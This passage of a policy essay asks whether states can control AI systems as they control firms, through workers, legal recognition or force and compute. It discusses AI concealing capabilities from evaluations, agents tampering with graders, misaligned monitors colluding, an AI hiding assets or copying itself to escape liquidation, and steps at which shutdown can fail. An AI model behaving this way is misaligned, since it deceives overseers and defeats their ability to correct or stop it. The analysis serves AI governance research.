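Suppose shocks come in 2 percent of cycles and the aligned action uses up 10 percent of a copy's resources. If humans target their help perfectly and the lineage cannot restore itself, f is 0.20. If their targeting is 95 percent accurate, f falls to about 0.15, and if the lineage also has a tenth of the human restoration capacity, f falls to about 0.04. Once the lineage has about a fifth of the human capacity, selection favors no alignment, however accurate the humans are. Selection also favors no alignment when accuracy is about 86 percent or less, even if the lineage depends on humans completely.

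These results qualify the idea that being needed makes people safe. If humans help every system alike, a system gains no advantage over its competitors by serving them. A system that serves humans may help produce a larger and more capable human population, but its self-directed competitors benefit just as much. Similarly, a firm has no reason to please employees it needs if they will stay whatever it does.

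Lineages can also use resources to restore themselves. In the model, once this protects them more than helping humans does, selection favors lineages that stop helping altogether.

Accurate targeting takes people time and effort, and those who never check also benefit from it. In Lo and Zhao's model, when everyone benefits equally, people who check do worse than those who do not, and they gradually disappear. Checking can survive if it brings some extra private benefit, but only if enough people already do it. This result assumes that people inherit their checking habits over generations, each lasting 25 to 120 AI training cycles. People can change their behavior much faster than that by passing a law or joining a union. The incentive to let others check is real, but the model is a poor guide to how quickly checking would disappear.

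Complete dependence still gives humans some protection in the model, even when it produces too little alignment. Lo and Zhao assume that a shrinking human population can restore fewer AI systems and that there is a limit to how strongly AI can affect human growth. Under these assumptions, humans cannot die out if the AI cannot restore itself, because shocks would reduce the AI population first. In one simulation, selection favored an aligned share of 0.20 when humans needed 0.32. The human population declined until the AI population collapsed, and then recovered. Needing people may therefore keep an AI system from wiping them out but not from doing great harm, much like the states that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

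### Obedience, knowledge and coordination

Employees obey harmful orders. In the Arbital comparison, Yudkowsky concedes that tobacco companies have sometimes behaved like psychopaths toward the outside world, but replies that even these companies are made up of people who might balk if the firm tried to turn them into paperclips, his usual example of what a superhuman AI with a careless goal might do. However, many harms fall between selling cigarettes and killing the whole staff. We can't tell from one industry how often employees go along with harm, but the tobacco industry shows that a firm can need thousands of people and still do serious damage with their help.

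Emerson's account of authority helps explain which orders people refuse. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, Emerson wrote, the faculty would side with the professor. Employees judge an order partly by whether their colleagues regard it as part of the job. Refusal is therefore a better safeguard against strange orders than against harmful ones that have become routine, such as orders to sell cigarettes at a tobacco company.

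Employees' obedience can also help the state, which needed Standard Oil's staff to take orders from the new boards after the breakup. On this view, control requires employees who will switch sides when the state tells them to, even if they have no moral objection to what the firm was doing. Strikes and refusals at real firms can show how often employees switch.

People also gain nothing from being needed if they cannot use that need to bargain. American farms relied heavily on horses and mules until tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, and most of the population then disappeared, as Mohseni notes. Even while the horses were needed, they had little influence over their owners, because horses could not agree to stop work until conditions improved.

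People can make such agreements only if they know what they are working for. A pipeline worker at Standard Oil in 1895 could not tell from the oil in the pipe whether the company that employed him was independent or still took orders from the old trustees. If a harmful plan consists of many ordinary tasks, each employee may do a harmless part without learning the plan's purpose.

Mohseni also analyzes an AI that hides how capable it is. Humans in this part of the model would halt a highly capable AI if they recognized it, but they see only what the AI displays and what an evaluation detects. The AI benefits from hiding if its loss from doing so is less than the value of continuing to operate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 10 units to the AI and the evaluation catches 30 percent of attempts, the AI benefits whenever that loss is less than 7 units. As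 long as highly capable systems are not too common, all of them hide, including those that care about humans. The humans could still halt the AI, but they do not know when to do it.

Stricter penalties do not necessarily help. Lo and Zhao find that when evaluation is imperfect, strong penalties can favor systems that merely look aligned or that evade control. They cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

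Employees who know enough must still act together. A firm with 1,000 employees might be able to operate with 800 and fire anyone who refuses an order, unless more than 200 refuse at once. An employee who expects 50 others to refuse will probably obey, because she would lose her job and change nothing. All 1,000 may therefore obey even if they all want to refuse, because each expects the others to obey. Emerson's remedy is a coalition that deals with the firm as a single actor. Mohseni finds the same weakness between groups of people, since an AI that can buy the help it needs from any of several competing groups doesn't have to pay a group more than that group would get without a deal.

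A public court order can solve much of this problem. It states which acts are forbidden, so employees do not have to work out the firm's plans for themselves. It also reaches everyone at about the same time, so each employee can expect the others to have read it and to fear the same punishment. The treasurers of Standard Oil's subsidiaries did not need a union to withhold dividends from the parent in 1911, because each could expect the others to do the same.

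## The view that firms are controlled through the law that recognizes them

Another version of the dependence explanation holds that states can control firms because a firm cannot securely own, borrow or sign anything without the law, and the state can change or withdraw what the law provides. Loyal employees would be little help to a firm that had lost its legal standing. The 1911 Standard Oil decree, for example, made the parent company's shares in its subsidiaries useless for running them, as well as threatening the subsidiaries' treasurers with punishment.

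### How much of a corporation the law creates

According to the concession theory, a corporation exists only because the state has granted it existence. States once did this through a separate charter for each corporation. Chief Justice John Marshall took this view in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), where he called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". Under the theory, a state that dissolves a corporation is taking back its own grant.

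According to the real-entity theory, which the German jurist Otto von Gierke developed in the nineteenth century, people form groups with purposes of their own whether or not a state approves, and the law only acknowledges these groups. Dissolving a corporation removes its legal standing, but the group may survive.

The concession theory describes legal persons well, and the real-entity theory describes group agents well. Ohio's ruling against the Standard trust ended a legal arrangement, but the same people kept running the business.

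A state that accepts the concession theory may still have limited power over the firms it charters. Marshall's court held that New Hampshire could not rewrite Dartmouth College's charter, because the charter was a contract protected by the Constitution. States later reserved the right to amend the charters they granted. In 1926 the philosopher John Dewey observed that lawyers had used each theory to support opposite conclusions. Control of firms depends more on whether recognition gives a firm something it needs and cannot get elsewhere than on which theory the state accepts.

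### Asset partitioning

Two American law professors, Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, argued in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000) that firms depend on the law for asset partitioning. This is the legal separation of a firm's property from that of its owners, so that the firm and its owners each have their own creditors. Owners and managers could write most other rules of company law into contracts, including how to choose managers and divide profits.

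Suppose a woman owns a bakery with equipment worth $100,000. The bakery owes its flour supplier $60,000, she owes a bank $140,000 for a failed investment, and she has no other property. If the law does not distinguish her from the bakery, there is $100,000 to cover $200,000 of debt, and each creditor recovers half of what it is owed. The supplier gets $30,000 and the bank $70,000. If the bakery is a separate legal person whose creditors are paid first from its assets, the supplier gets its full $60,000 and the bank gets the remaining $40,000. The supplier can then decide whether to sell to the bakery on credit without investigating the owner's other debts.

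Partitioning also keeps a business from being broken up to pay an owner's personal debts. If ten people own the bakery and one of them cannot pay a personal debt, her bank might want to sell the ovens. If the ovens sold for only $70,000 separately, the sale would destroy $30,000 of value, and most of that loss would fall on the other nine owners. In a typical corporation, the bank can take her shares but not the ovens.

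Limited liability protects the owners' property from the firm's creditors. If the bakery fails with $20,000 in assets and $60,000 in debts, the supplier loses $40,000 even if the owner has a valuable house. Hansmann and Kraakman thought owners could get much of this protection by writing the limit into each agreement with a supplier. Such a clause would not bind someone the bakery had poisoned, since she never agreed to it.

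Giving the supplier first claim on the bakery is much harder by contract. The owner would need every personal creditor, present and future, to agree to rank behind the supplier. A company with 1,000 shareholders who each had five creditors would need 5,000 agreements, and more whenever a shareholder borrowed or sold shares. Each shareholder would also be tempted to leave the clause out, because she would get a cheaper loan while the other shareholders shared the cost. Hansmann and Kraakman concluded that contracts alone could not achieve this in practice. A legal rule can achieve it because it binds creditors even if they haven't signed an agreement.

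Standard Oil's early trust separated the owners' oil property from their other affairs. But a trust also needs courts to stop a trustee's personal creditors from taking the property he holds for others. The argument is weaker for a firm that never borrows or whose owners have no debts. It concerns how expensive it would be to do without the law, so it is compatible with some organizations operating without legal recognition.

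### How the state uses the separation

To keep a firm's property separate, the law has to establish what the firm owns and who can act for it. A court can use the same information to summon the firm and seize its assets. The *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), a draft company law from Argentina's executive branch dated 28 May 2026, contains most of the usual instruments. It would require a company to register its members, its administrators and an address, which may be electronic. Notices sent to that address would bind the company, so a company with no office could not avoid a lawsuit by being hard to find.

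Once a court has fined a firm, it can collect the money from the firm's accounts. If an Argentine company's main and continuing business were criminal, article 17 would allow a court to dissolve the company, even without a criminal conviction. A liquidator chosen by the judge would sell the assets, pay the creditors and give the remainder to the state for public education. The partners and administrators would be liable for the company's debts and the harm it caused, but partners who proved their good faith would avoid this liability and keep their share of the remainder.

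After a dissolution, outsiders have their own reasons to stop dealing with the old managers, even if they don't disapprove of the firm or feel any loyalty to the state. A bank that pays out on the managers' signature may have to pay again, and someone who buys a building from them may not own it. The legal view has an advantage over the employee view here, because a firm can choose and reward its staff but has little influence over the self-interest of every possible bank and buyer.

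The separation also limits what the state can collect. A fine of $500,000 on the bakery brings in at most $100,000, however rich its owner is. Article 3 of the Argentine draft contains the usual exception, which lets a court disregard a company's separate personality if somebody uses the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights. The court can then make the partners or controllers pay, but only in that case, and under the article judges are to use the power sparingly.

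### Milei and Harari on companies run by AI

On 4 June 2026, Javier Milei, Argentina's president, proposed "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots in an article in the *Financial Times*. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper four days later, under the title "We should not grant legal personhood to AI agents". The Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026) reports his central claim that legal status would give AI "a master key" to financial, economic and political systems. A company can open accounts, own businesses, sue people and lobby politicians. Harari feared that a country that gave AI these powers could become an "AI-state", where non-human corporations might govern the inhabitants.

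He accepted that AI-run companies could create enormous wealth, according to Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores y expertos advierten*. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* summarizes his worry that an AI system, unlike an executive, cannot go to prison for what its firm does, so it might take risks or exploit loopholes that a human would avoid.

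Milei answered on 18 June in an official statement, the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He wrote that legal personhood gives an organization a net worth and puts its legal relationships in one place. If AI-run companies are riskier than others, he argued, knowing which assets a victim can claim matters more. The law could dissolve such a company, seize or freeze its assets to satisfy a claim, or hold it liable. He added that humans also exploit loopholes, and that nobody had proposed abolishing corporations after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron.

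The disagreement resembles the older one about corporations. Harari treats recognition as something the state grants and can refuse. Milei's defense works best if autonomous AI businesses will exist anyway and the law can only choose whether to acknowledge them. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports Milei's argument that regulators would deal with a named structure rather than unaccountable software operating out of sight.

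Milei also wrote that he would rather have a net worth to claim against than no protection at all, but victims of an AI system already have some protection. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Mark Brakel (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, points out that current law treats AI systems as tools and holds the companies that create them responsible. He expects personhood to become a liability shield, because a firm could set up an AI entity to take risks the firm itself would avoid, then let the entity fail if things went wrong.

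Suppose a bank with $10 billion runs a trading system that earns $200,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and causes $50 million of damage to other people in the remaining case. The expected damage is $500,000 and the expected profit only $198,000, so a bank that had to pay for the damage would not use the system. If the bank puts the system into a separate company with assets of $1 million, that company can lose at most $1 million, so its expected loss is $10,000 and the system looks profitable. Victims would recover two cents on the dollar unless a court disregarded the separation. The company would need at least $19.8 million at stake, or insurance priced to reflect the risk, to make the system unprofitable.

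Milei could reply that ordinary companies create the same problem. Their managers, however, also risk prison and their careers, and Harari's point is that an AI manager risks neither. Milei thought Harari had contradicted himself because, according to Milei, he had also written that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI, which would do everything it could to avoid it. If so, Milei argued, an AI would have more to lose than a human executive and would probably obey the law and take few risks.

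The two claims are compatible. An AI that fears bankruptcy has a reason to obey the law when that is the safest way to keep its company solvent. If the company is about to fail, the same fear is a reason to try fraud or a desperate gamble, since the punishment is no worse than what will happen otherwise. An AI that wanted above all to survive might also hide assets from the court or keep a copy of itself where the liquidator could not reach it. Brakel stresses that AI systems can make thousands of copies of themselves with nearly the same interests, and says nobody knows whether taking an AI's money or threatening to switch it off works like a fine or a prison sentence. Milei's claim that AI firms will be more cautious than humans is a guess, as he partly admits, and Harari's fear that they will be reckless is also untested.

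Milei is also calm because he expects AI to lower the cost of starting a business, which would produce more and smaller firms, each always close to irrelevance. He worries more about governments, because only they have a monopoly on power. If he is right about size, no single firm would be hard for a court to deal with. But a thousand small firms running copies of one system could act together, and courts would have to establish the connection before treating them as one, as the federal government had to do with Standard Oil's subsidiaries.

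### The Dutch East India Company

Both men cited the Dutch East India Company, one of the first modern companies to become a legal person. In a passage quoted by Ámbito, Milei credited its founding on 20 March 1602 with giving the world the limited liability company. He thought Dutch corporate law, along with the machines, had helped complete the Industrial Revolution, and he wanted a legal form that would do for AI what the company had done for trade.

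Harari treated the same company as a warning. According to The Next Web, he wrote that its most consequential act was burning down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, after which it ruled the region as a private empire. It built its colonial capital, Batavia, on the site, which is now Jakarta. He suggested that Buenos Aires might become a "new Batavia" rather than the financial center Milei hoped for.

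Milei replied that the comparison was inaccurate. He argued that the Dutch state had caused and allowed the abuse by delegating sovereign powers to the company, including the right to govern territory, use military force and make treaties. An AI company would have none of these powers and would be subject to the law like any other firm.

He is right that the two kinds of power are separable. A modern firm can own property and sue without being allowed to wage war, and the conquest of Jayakarta needed soldiers and ships as well as capital. But the Dutch government delegated military powers to the Dutch East India Company because the company was useful to it, particularly against Spain and Portugal. A government that found an AI company equally useful might do the same. Harari's argument also does not require formal delegation, since he feared that wealth and access to the courts would bring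 political influence.

The Dutch East India Company always depended on the state for its charter, but its officers in Asia were hard to control. A ship from the Netherlands took most of a year to reach them, so they could finish a conquest before the government could intervene. The Dutch state took over the company in 1796 and let the charter lapse at the end of 1799. By then the company was deep in debt, so its end is poor evidence that the law could have restrained it when it was strong.

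### What the Argentine bill contains

The bill is less radical than Milei's article. In an analysis published on 3 July 2026 by CNA, a Singaporean news organization, lawyers said that the new companies would need a human administrator. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a center for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, told CNA it would be "too wild a first step to dispense with human agency entirely".

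The text of 28 May supports the lawyers. Article 14 defines an automated company as one that carries on its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. It can take any of the forms open to other companies, but must declare its automation in its statutes and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company is liable with its own assets for harm that its AI systems cause. The company is the legal person, and the AI system that runs it has no legal status of its own.

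Under article 88, one or more human or legal persons must administer every company. If the administrator is another company, article 92 requires that company to appoint a human to do the job and to share liability for the appointee's actions. Article 102 allows administrators to let AI make decisions but keeps them responsible for setting up the system and supervising its results. Under article 1, a company consists of one or more persons who contribute to a business and share in its profits and losses, which does not fit The Next Web's subheading describing a company "with no shareholders at all". But a shareholder may itself be a company, so there may be several companies between a company and its human owners.

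The human administrator partly answers Harari, since there is somebody to punish, but her liability is limited. Article 101 makes administrators pay for damage only if they broke their duties intentionally or negligently, and it rules out strict liability, which applies regardless of fault. If an administrator configured and supervised the system with reasonable care and it still did something disastrous, the victims could claim only the company's assets, and Article 30 lets the partners decide how much capital to provide. According to Ámbito, specialists also expect it to be hard to show who acted maliciously or negligently when an autonomous system causes serious harm.

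Article 101 applies to anyone who regularly runs a company without holding the office of administrator, so it would cover a person who hid behind a nominal administrator. If an AI system really made the decisions, it would apply to nobody. iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* considers the problem from the victim's side, arguing that a company can have its own assets and limited liability, but that the law has never accepted a company with nobody responsible behind it.

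Ámbito traces the idea to an academic paper by Emiliano Kargieman, who heads the satellite company Satellogic. His proposal included supervisory bodies, insurance, a committee of humans who would share liability, and an off switch. The government left these out. Insurance would have mattered most in the trading example above, because a fair premium to cover the $49 million that the company could not pay would be about $490,000, more than twice the expected profit.

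The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a rival bill in the lower house of Congress, is easy to confuse with the government's because both use the term "automated company". It does require insurance for larger or riskier automated companies. Every automated company must also have a human compliance officer living in Argentina. If the post stays empty for thirty days, the administrators and partners who allowed this become personally liable for obligations that arise during the vacancy.

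The government's bill goes further by making decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, a type of company with at least one human representative. A DAO's members hold digital tokens, and its rules run partly as software. The representative would be liable only for intentional harm, abuse of powers, or breaches of the law, the statutes or instructions. A founder, called the promoter, would have unlimited liability for the cost of setting up the DAO, but the company would take over those obligations once registered.

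A DAO must also keep a record of who owns each token. Ricardo Mihura Estrada, a former president of Bitcoin Argentina, told CNA that this would be difficult for an industry built around anonymity. A representative of the presidential spokesperson's office replied that anonymous DAOs could continue outside the new rules but would not get their legal benefits. The state's influence over a DAO would depend on how much the DAO wanted those benefits. A DAO that removed the identification of its members would be dissolved under article 265. Dissolution would end the legal person but would not by itself stop the software.

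The bill would also speed up recognition. For one simplified type of company, article 251 gives the registry twenty-four hours to register a new firm after checking only its formal documents. Officials would have almost no chance to refuse a dangerous company at the start, so the state would have to rely mostly on the courts to act against it later. Argentina's provinces run many of the registries, and the Senado de Corrientes' *Resolución Nº 14* raised the registration articles, among others, as a question of provincial autonomy.

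These provisions may change. The government sent the bill to Congress in late May, and a Senate committee took it up again in August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Experts who appeared before the committee disagreed about the bill (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026). The same month, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the government had decided to amend the bill in response to objections, with the main change affecting automated companies. The bill was still in committee in late September, according to Ámbito.

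If it passes, automated companies will be useful test cases. They would have legal recognition and at least one responsible human but no ordinary workforce, so nobody could control them through a strike or a mass refusal to work. If courts could fine and dissolve them as easily as other firms, employees' cooperation would seem less necessary for the law to control firms. We would learn little from them about AI systems that could do without legal recognition.

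### Giving AI systems something to lose

A fine on an automated company in Argentina would fall on its partners, because the AI system would own nothing. The system would have a reason to avoid the fine only if somebody had given it the goal of making the company money. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems with goals of their own the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. They argue that these rights would make humans safer, and their argument does not depend on AI systems having any welfare to protect.

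Without such rights, they argue, humans and a capable AI with different goals are in a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Humans can switch the AI off or retrain it at any time, and the AI has no legal way to keep anything it earns. A promise to pay it for its work would be worthless because no court would enforce it. Just forbidding people to mistreat AI systems would change little, in their view. Enforceable contracts would allow many small trades over a long period, and an AI that attacked would lose all future trades.

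Suppose trade with humans is worth 5 units a year to the AI, and each year there is a 90 percent chance that it will continue into the next. The expected value of trading is 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50. If an attack would bring 30 units and end the trade, the AI does better by continuing to trade. If trade were worth only 2 units a year, its expected value would be 20, and the AI would do better by attacking. Rights help by making the trade possible, but they do not determine how much it is worth.

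Mohseni replies that trade protects humans only while the AI needs them or humans can hurt it. Salib and Goldstein make an exception for the most capable AIs, which they write "may simply not need anything from humans". Their proposal is therefore consistent with Mohseni's model, and the remaining disagreement is about how long trade will protect humans.

Mohseni adds that a deal can be peaceful and legal and still be bad for people. In bargaining, each side can count only on what it would get if the talks failed, and for humans that might be much less than they had before AI. On Mohseni's scale, human welfare before AI was about 0.63. If a conflict would reduce that by 60 percent, to about 0.25, humans would accept a deal worth 0.30. Courts could enforce that deal as a valid contract even though it gave humans less than half of what they once had.

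The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, hoped that a law accepted by all parties would let humans live on income from what they own, as retired people do. Retired people can rely on this partly because younger people expect to retire too and the state protects everybody's savings. An AI system would need a similar reason to respect human property once it became stronger. Its earlier promises would not be enough because, as Mohseni notes from the theory of conflict, a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. The other party may then prefer to fight while it still can, and Salib and Goldstein want rights to prevent this.

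## The view that control rests on force and physical inputs

On this view, states can control firms because firms occupy buildings, act through people whom the police can arrest and use supplies that others can cut off. A government that wants to stop a factory can send police to lock the gates and arrest the directors, and it can order the power company to cut the line. The police can do this without the workers' consent and whether or not the law recognizes the factory's owner. Cooperative employees and legal recognition make control easier, but a state with enough police could manage without them.

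In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber defined the modern state by its means because he thought it could not be defined by its aims. He called it a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Everyone else may use force only as far as the state permits. A company's guards can throw out a trespasser because the state lets them, but they cannot keep out a marshal with a warrant. Weber did not think states normally rule by force, and the breakup of Standard Oil, where the threat of force may have been enough, fits his account.

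Whether a state needs the staff's cooperation to control a firm, or whether cooperation only makes control easier, depends on how much force the state has. Suppose a firm has 200 sites, and occupying each one takes 20 officers per shift for three shifts a day. The state needs 12,000 officers to occupy them all. If the staff obey a court order instead, it needs only a few lawyers and clerks. A state with 50,000 officers to spare could control the firm without the staff's cooperation, but a state with 5,000 would need it.

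It is also easier to stop a firm's activity by force than to change it. Police can stop a refinery from making gasoline, but they can't make it produce cleaner gasoline unless somebody there knows how and agrees to do it.

### Police and officials can refuse too

Weber wrote that any lasting rule requires a staff who obey and the material means of using force, such as weapons and supplies. The staff obey partly because they consider the ruler's authority legitimate, but also because they want their pay and status. Weber called the fear of losing these the final basis of their solidarity with the ruler.

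Force therefore still requires human cooperation, but the cooperation can come from police rather than employees. A firm can hire loyal employees and reward them well, but it has much less influence over who joins the police. Police could still enter the building of a company that had no employees to go on strike.

Modern states have also made themselves less dependent on any one official. Weber explains that in some earlier states, aristocrats owned the means of administration and war, so a ruler had to share power with them. Modern officials own none of these things, just as factory workers do not own the machines they use. The state still needs enough police officers to obey, but an officer who resigns leaves the weapon and patrol car behind for a replacement.

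Officials in a modern state obey an order mainly because they believe it follows valid rules. Weber thought a good civil servant carries out even an order that seems wrong to her, and that the whole apparatus would collapse without this discipline. But this concern for valid rules can also delay enforcement. An engineer at a power company who receives an unusual order to disconnect a customer may wait for a lawyer to confirm it. A state can act against an organization that has no legal standing, but it still needs law to organize its own staff.

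A state could replace some of its enforcers with AI systems, which would not refuse orders for the reasons that people do. Mohseni, who used a bargaining model to show when humans have leverage over AI, argues that this would not solve the problem, because people's safety would then depend on whether the AI enforcing the law cares about them.

One of Mohseni's results describes how such enforcement could collapse. Suppose aligned AI systems leave 30 percent of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything and so grow faster. Monitors catch a misaligned system 80 percent of the time and take half its resources. The expected penalty is 40 percent, more than the 30 percent it gains by keeping everything, so misaligned systems die out. Now suppose the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, and misaligned monitors never catch anyone. Once a quarter of the population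 is misaligned, the detection rate falls to 60 percent and the expected penalty to 30 percent. Above that point, misaligned systems take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor.

### What a seized plant is worth

A state that occupies a refinery gets the tanks and pipes but not the knowledge of how to run them. Iran had this problem when it nationalized its oil industry in 1951 and the British technicians left. This is a strong objection to the claim that force is enough to take over a firm, since a takeover is supposed to leave the state with a working firm, but a weaker objection to the claim that force is enough to stop a firm from operating.

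A threat of seizure can still work when the plant would be worth little afterwards. Suppose a refinery is worth $100 million with its staff and $10 million as scrap. The state would gain only $10 million by seizing it, but the owners would lose $100 million, so they have a strong reason to obey if they believe the threat.

A threat to close an oil company may not be credible if the public needs its gasoline. The Supreme Court softened the Standard Oil decree because of that need. A firm that supplies something essential is therefore harder to threaten with closure, even though its buildings are just as easy to enter. The same would be true of an AI system that ran hospitals and payment networks.

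Seizing an AI system differs from seizing a plant because the system acts as both the plant and the people who run it. A state that seized a data center and the model running there would not have to persuade engineers to hand over what the model had learned. But if the model pursued its own goals, it might refuse to work for the state or only pretend to cooperate. The state could switch off the machines or use the chips for something else more easily than it could take over the system's work.

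### Why chips and data centers are easy to find and withhold

Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity on which AI systems run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties of compute that explain why governments might control AI through it.

Compute is detectable because training and running advanced AI on a large scale often takes thousands of specialized chips in one place. A site with 100,000 chips that each draw one kilowatt, including cooling, would draw 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes. The developer could hardly hide that much demand from the power company.

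Compute is also excludable, meaning that its owner can keep others from using it. A chip held by one developer is unavailable to another, and a state can stop a shipment of chips at the border or lock the building where they are installed. Compute can also be quantified, because an inspector can count chips and estimate how much computation they can do in a month. There is no equally simple way to count ideas for better algorithms.

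Finally, Sastry and colleagues note that only a few companies can perform some of the steps in making advanced chips, such as design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints very fine circuit patterns with light. They also call the supply chain highly inelastic, meaning that buyers who lose one supplier cannot quickly get the same chips by offering another more money. They argue that governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI and to influence which systems get built, when and by whom.

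Control of the chip supply chain is better suited to preventing a dangerous system than to stopping one that is already running. An export ban might keep a developer from expanding next year, but the chips it already has will work until they wear out. To stop a running system, the state has to get the operator's cooperation, enter the building, or cut its power.

### Why copied weights are harder to control

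A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that access to trained models is much harder to restrict than access to chips, because weights are a file.

Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and each takes two bytes. The 200-gigabyte file fits on an ordinary external drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can copy it in about 27 minutes. If the model can run on eight of the one-kilowatt chips in the earlier example, it needs eight kilowatts, which an ordinary American house can supply. Compressing each weight to half a byte would reduce the file to 50 gigabytes and let smaller machines run the model, usually with some loss of quality.

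Withholding compute gives much more control over training a model than over running it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) make this point about the United States in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University. They write that running a model takes much less compute than training one, so a system could operate from many small, inconspicuous sites where nobody could have trained it. They think cutting power is unlikely to work if a system can restart elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

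Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Once thousands of people have saved the weights, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, as it could if people reached it only through the developer's own servers. A government would have to find every copy. This problem arises even if no copy escapes, since the developer has already given the model away.

Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a legal article for businesses, states that third-party data centers host nearly all current AI systems, so shutting down a data center would be an effective way to stop them. A remote shutdown works on a local device only if somebody has built in a way to reach the device and the user has not disabled that route. An open-weight model on a disconnected computer may have no such route.

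Control of large data centers would still limit what the copies could do. If a state closed the sites that held 90 percent of the available chips, the remaining chips could run only about a tenth as many copies at the same speed. This could greatly reduce the danger if it came from a million copies working together, but it would help little if a single copy could do the harm, for example by telling someone how to make a weapon.

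### Who has leverage over an input

The people who supply an AI system's physical inputs may have no power over it. Mohseni's point about competing groups of workers (Theorem 8) also applies to these suppliers. If identical suppliers compete, none has leverage, however much the AI needs the input.

Suppose electricity is worth 100 units to an AI system and costs a supplier 10 units to provide. A single supplier could charge close to 100. If two identical suppliers compete, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price falls to about 10. The price falls because the system can buy from either supplier, even though it needs electricity as much as before.

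If one country requires safety inspections that an AI developer dislikes and another offers equally good sites without them, the developer can build there instead. Mohseni's remedy is a coalition that controls the input jointly. A state can impose something similar within its own territory by forbidding every power company to supply a particular site, but it needs other states to agree if the restriction is to apply beyond its borders. Advanced chips give more leverage than electricity because fewer companies make them.

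Shutting a system down can require even more agreement than bargaining with it. If any one of ten suppliers could keep the system running, all ten must refuse to supply it. If each refuses with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others, the chance that all ten refuse is only about 35 percent.

Whoever controls a scarce input may use it for private benefit. In an example Mohseni computed, a small elite controls what the AI depends on, such as chips and their supply chain. The elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI does not care about humans at all. The rest of the population needs a highly aligned AI much earlier if they also have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. Most people could then be worse off even though people were better off on average. The example depends on the parameter values Mohseni chose, but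 it shows why a government's control over chips does not guarantee that the public controls AI.

### Whether anyone could switch computing off

According to Mondaq, the US government stopped access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos and Fable, in 2026 without cutting off their electricity. It ordered the company, under export control law, to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate American users from the others, so it disabled the models for everyone. The order worked because a company with employees and a legal address chose to obey. Anthropic may have obeyed because the state could have used force, so force may still have mattered. But the case does not show that the government could have stopped the models if Anthropic had been unwilling or unable to help.

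Colgan and colleagues examined that harder problem and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly enough. They describe six responses, in order of severity, and how each might fail:

1. The developer or the company using the system detects what it is doing, unless the system hides it.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system and cancels its passwords, unless it has others that nobody knows about.
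3. The developer shuts down the model, unless copies are running on machines it does not control.
4. The data center's operator shuts down the building, unless the operator is unwilling or unreachable. A court order could overcome a refusal but would take time.
5. The government orders network companies to cut the data center off, but missing a single connection could defeat the attempt.
6. A utility cuts the electricity, unless the data center has backup power or the system can use computers abroad.

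The first four responses depend on the cooperation of the companies closest to the system. Even the last two would usually require private companies to carry out the government's order. Colgan and colleagues think the courts offer the most realistic route if the companies will not act voluntarily, and they call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". In two recent cases, backup power kept data centers running after they lost their connection to the grid.

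In Colgan and colleagues' main scenario, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it on rented machines. The AI is not overwhelmingly powerful, but it breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends its owner false records so that nothing looks wrong. The original developer cannot stop the modified version. Officials could still find the machines and cut their power, but only if they discovered the problem, agreed on what to do and had clear authority to do it. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system might delay each stage by deceiving or threatening the people responsible.

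Some of these obstacles are legal, and a legislature could remove them. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, has proposed amending a cybersecurity bill so that regulations could give a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centers or of AI systems in them. Data centers would also install shutdown equipment and practice using it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. That would address part of Colgan and colleagues' criticism that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

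The British government rejected the idea in September 2026, after a member of the House of Lords proposed a similar power. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes the government's statement that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the country would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is again the problem of competing suppliers, and it is a good reason not to expect one country to stop AI everywhere, but a weaker reason to reject a power to stop a particular system inside a British data center.

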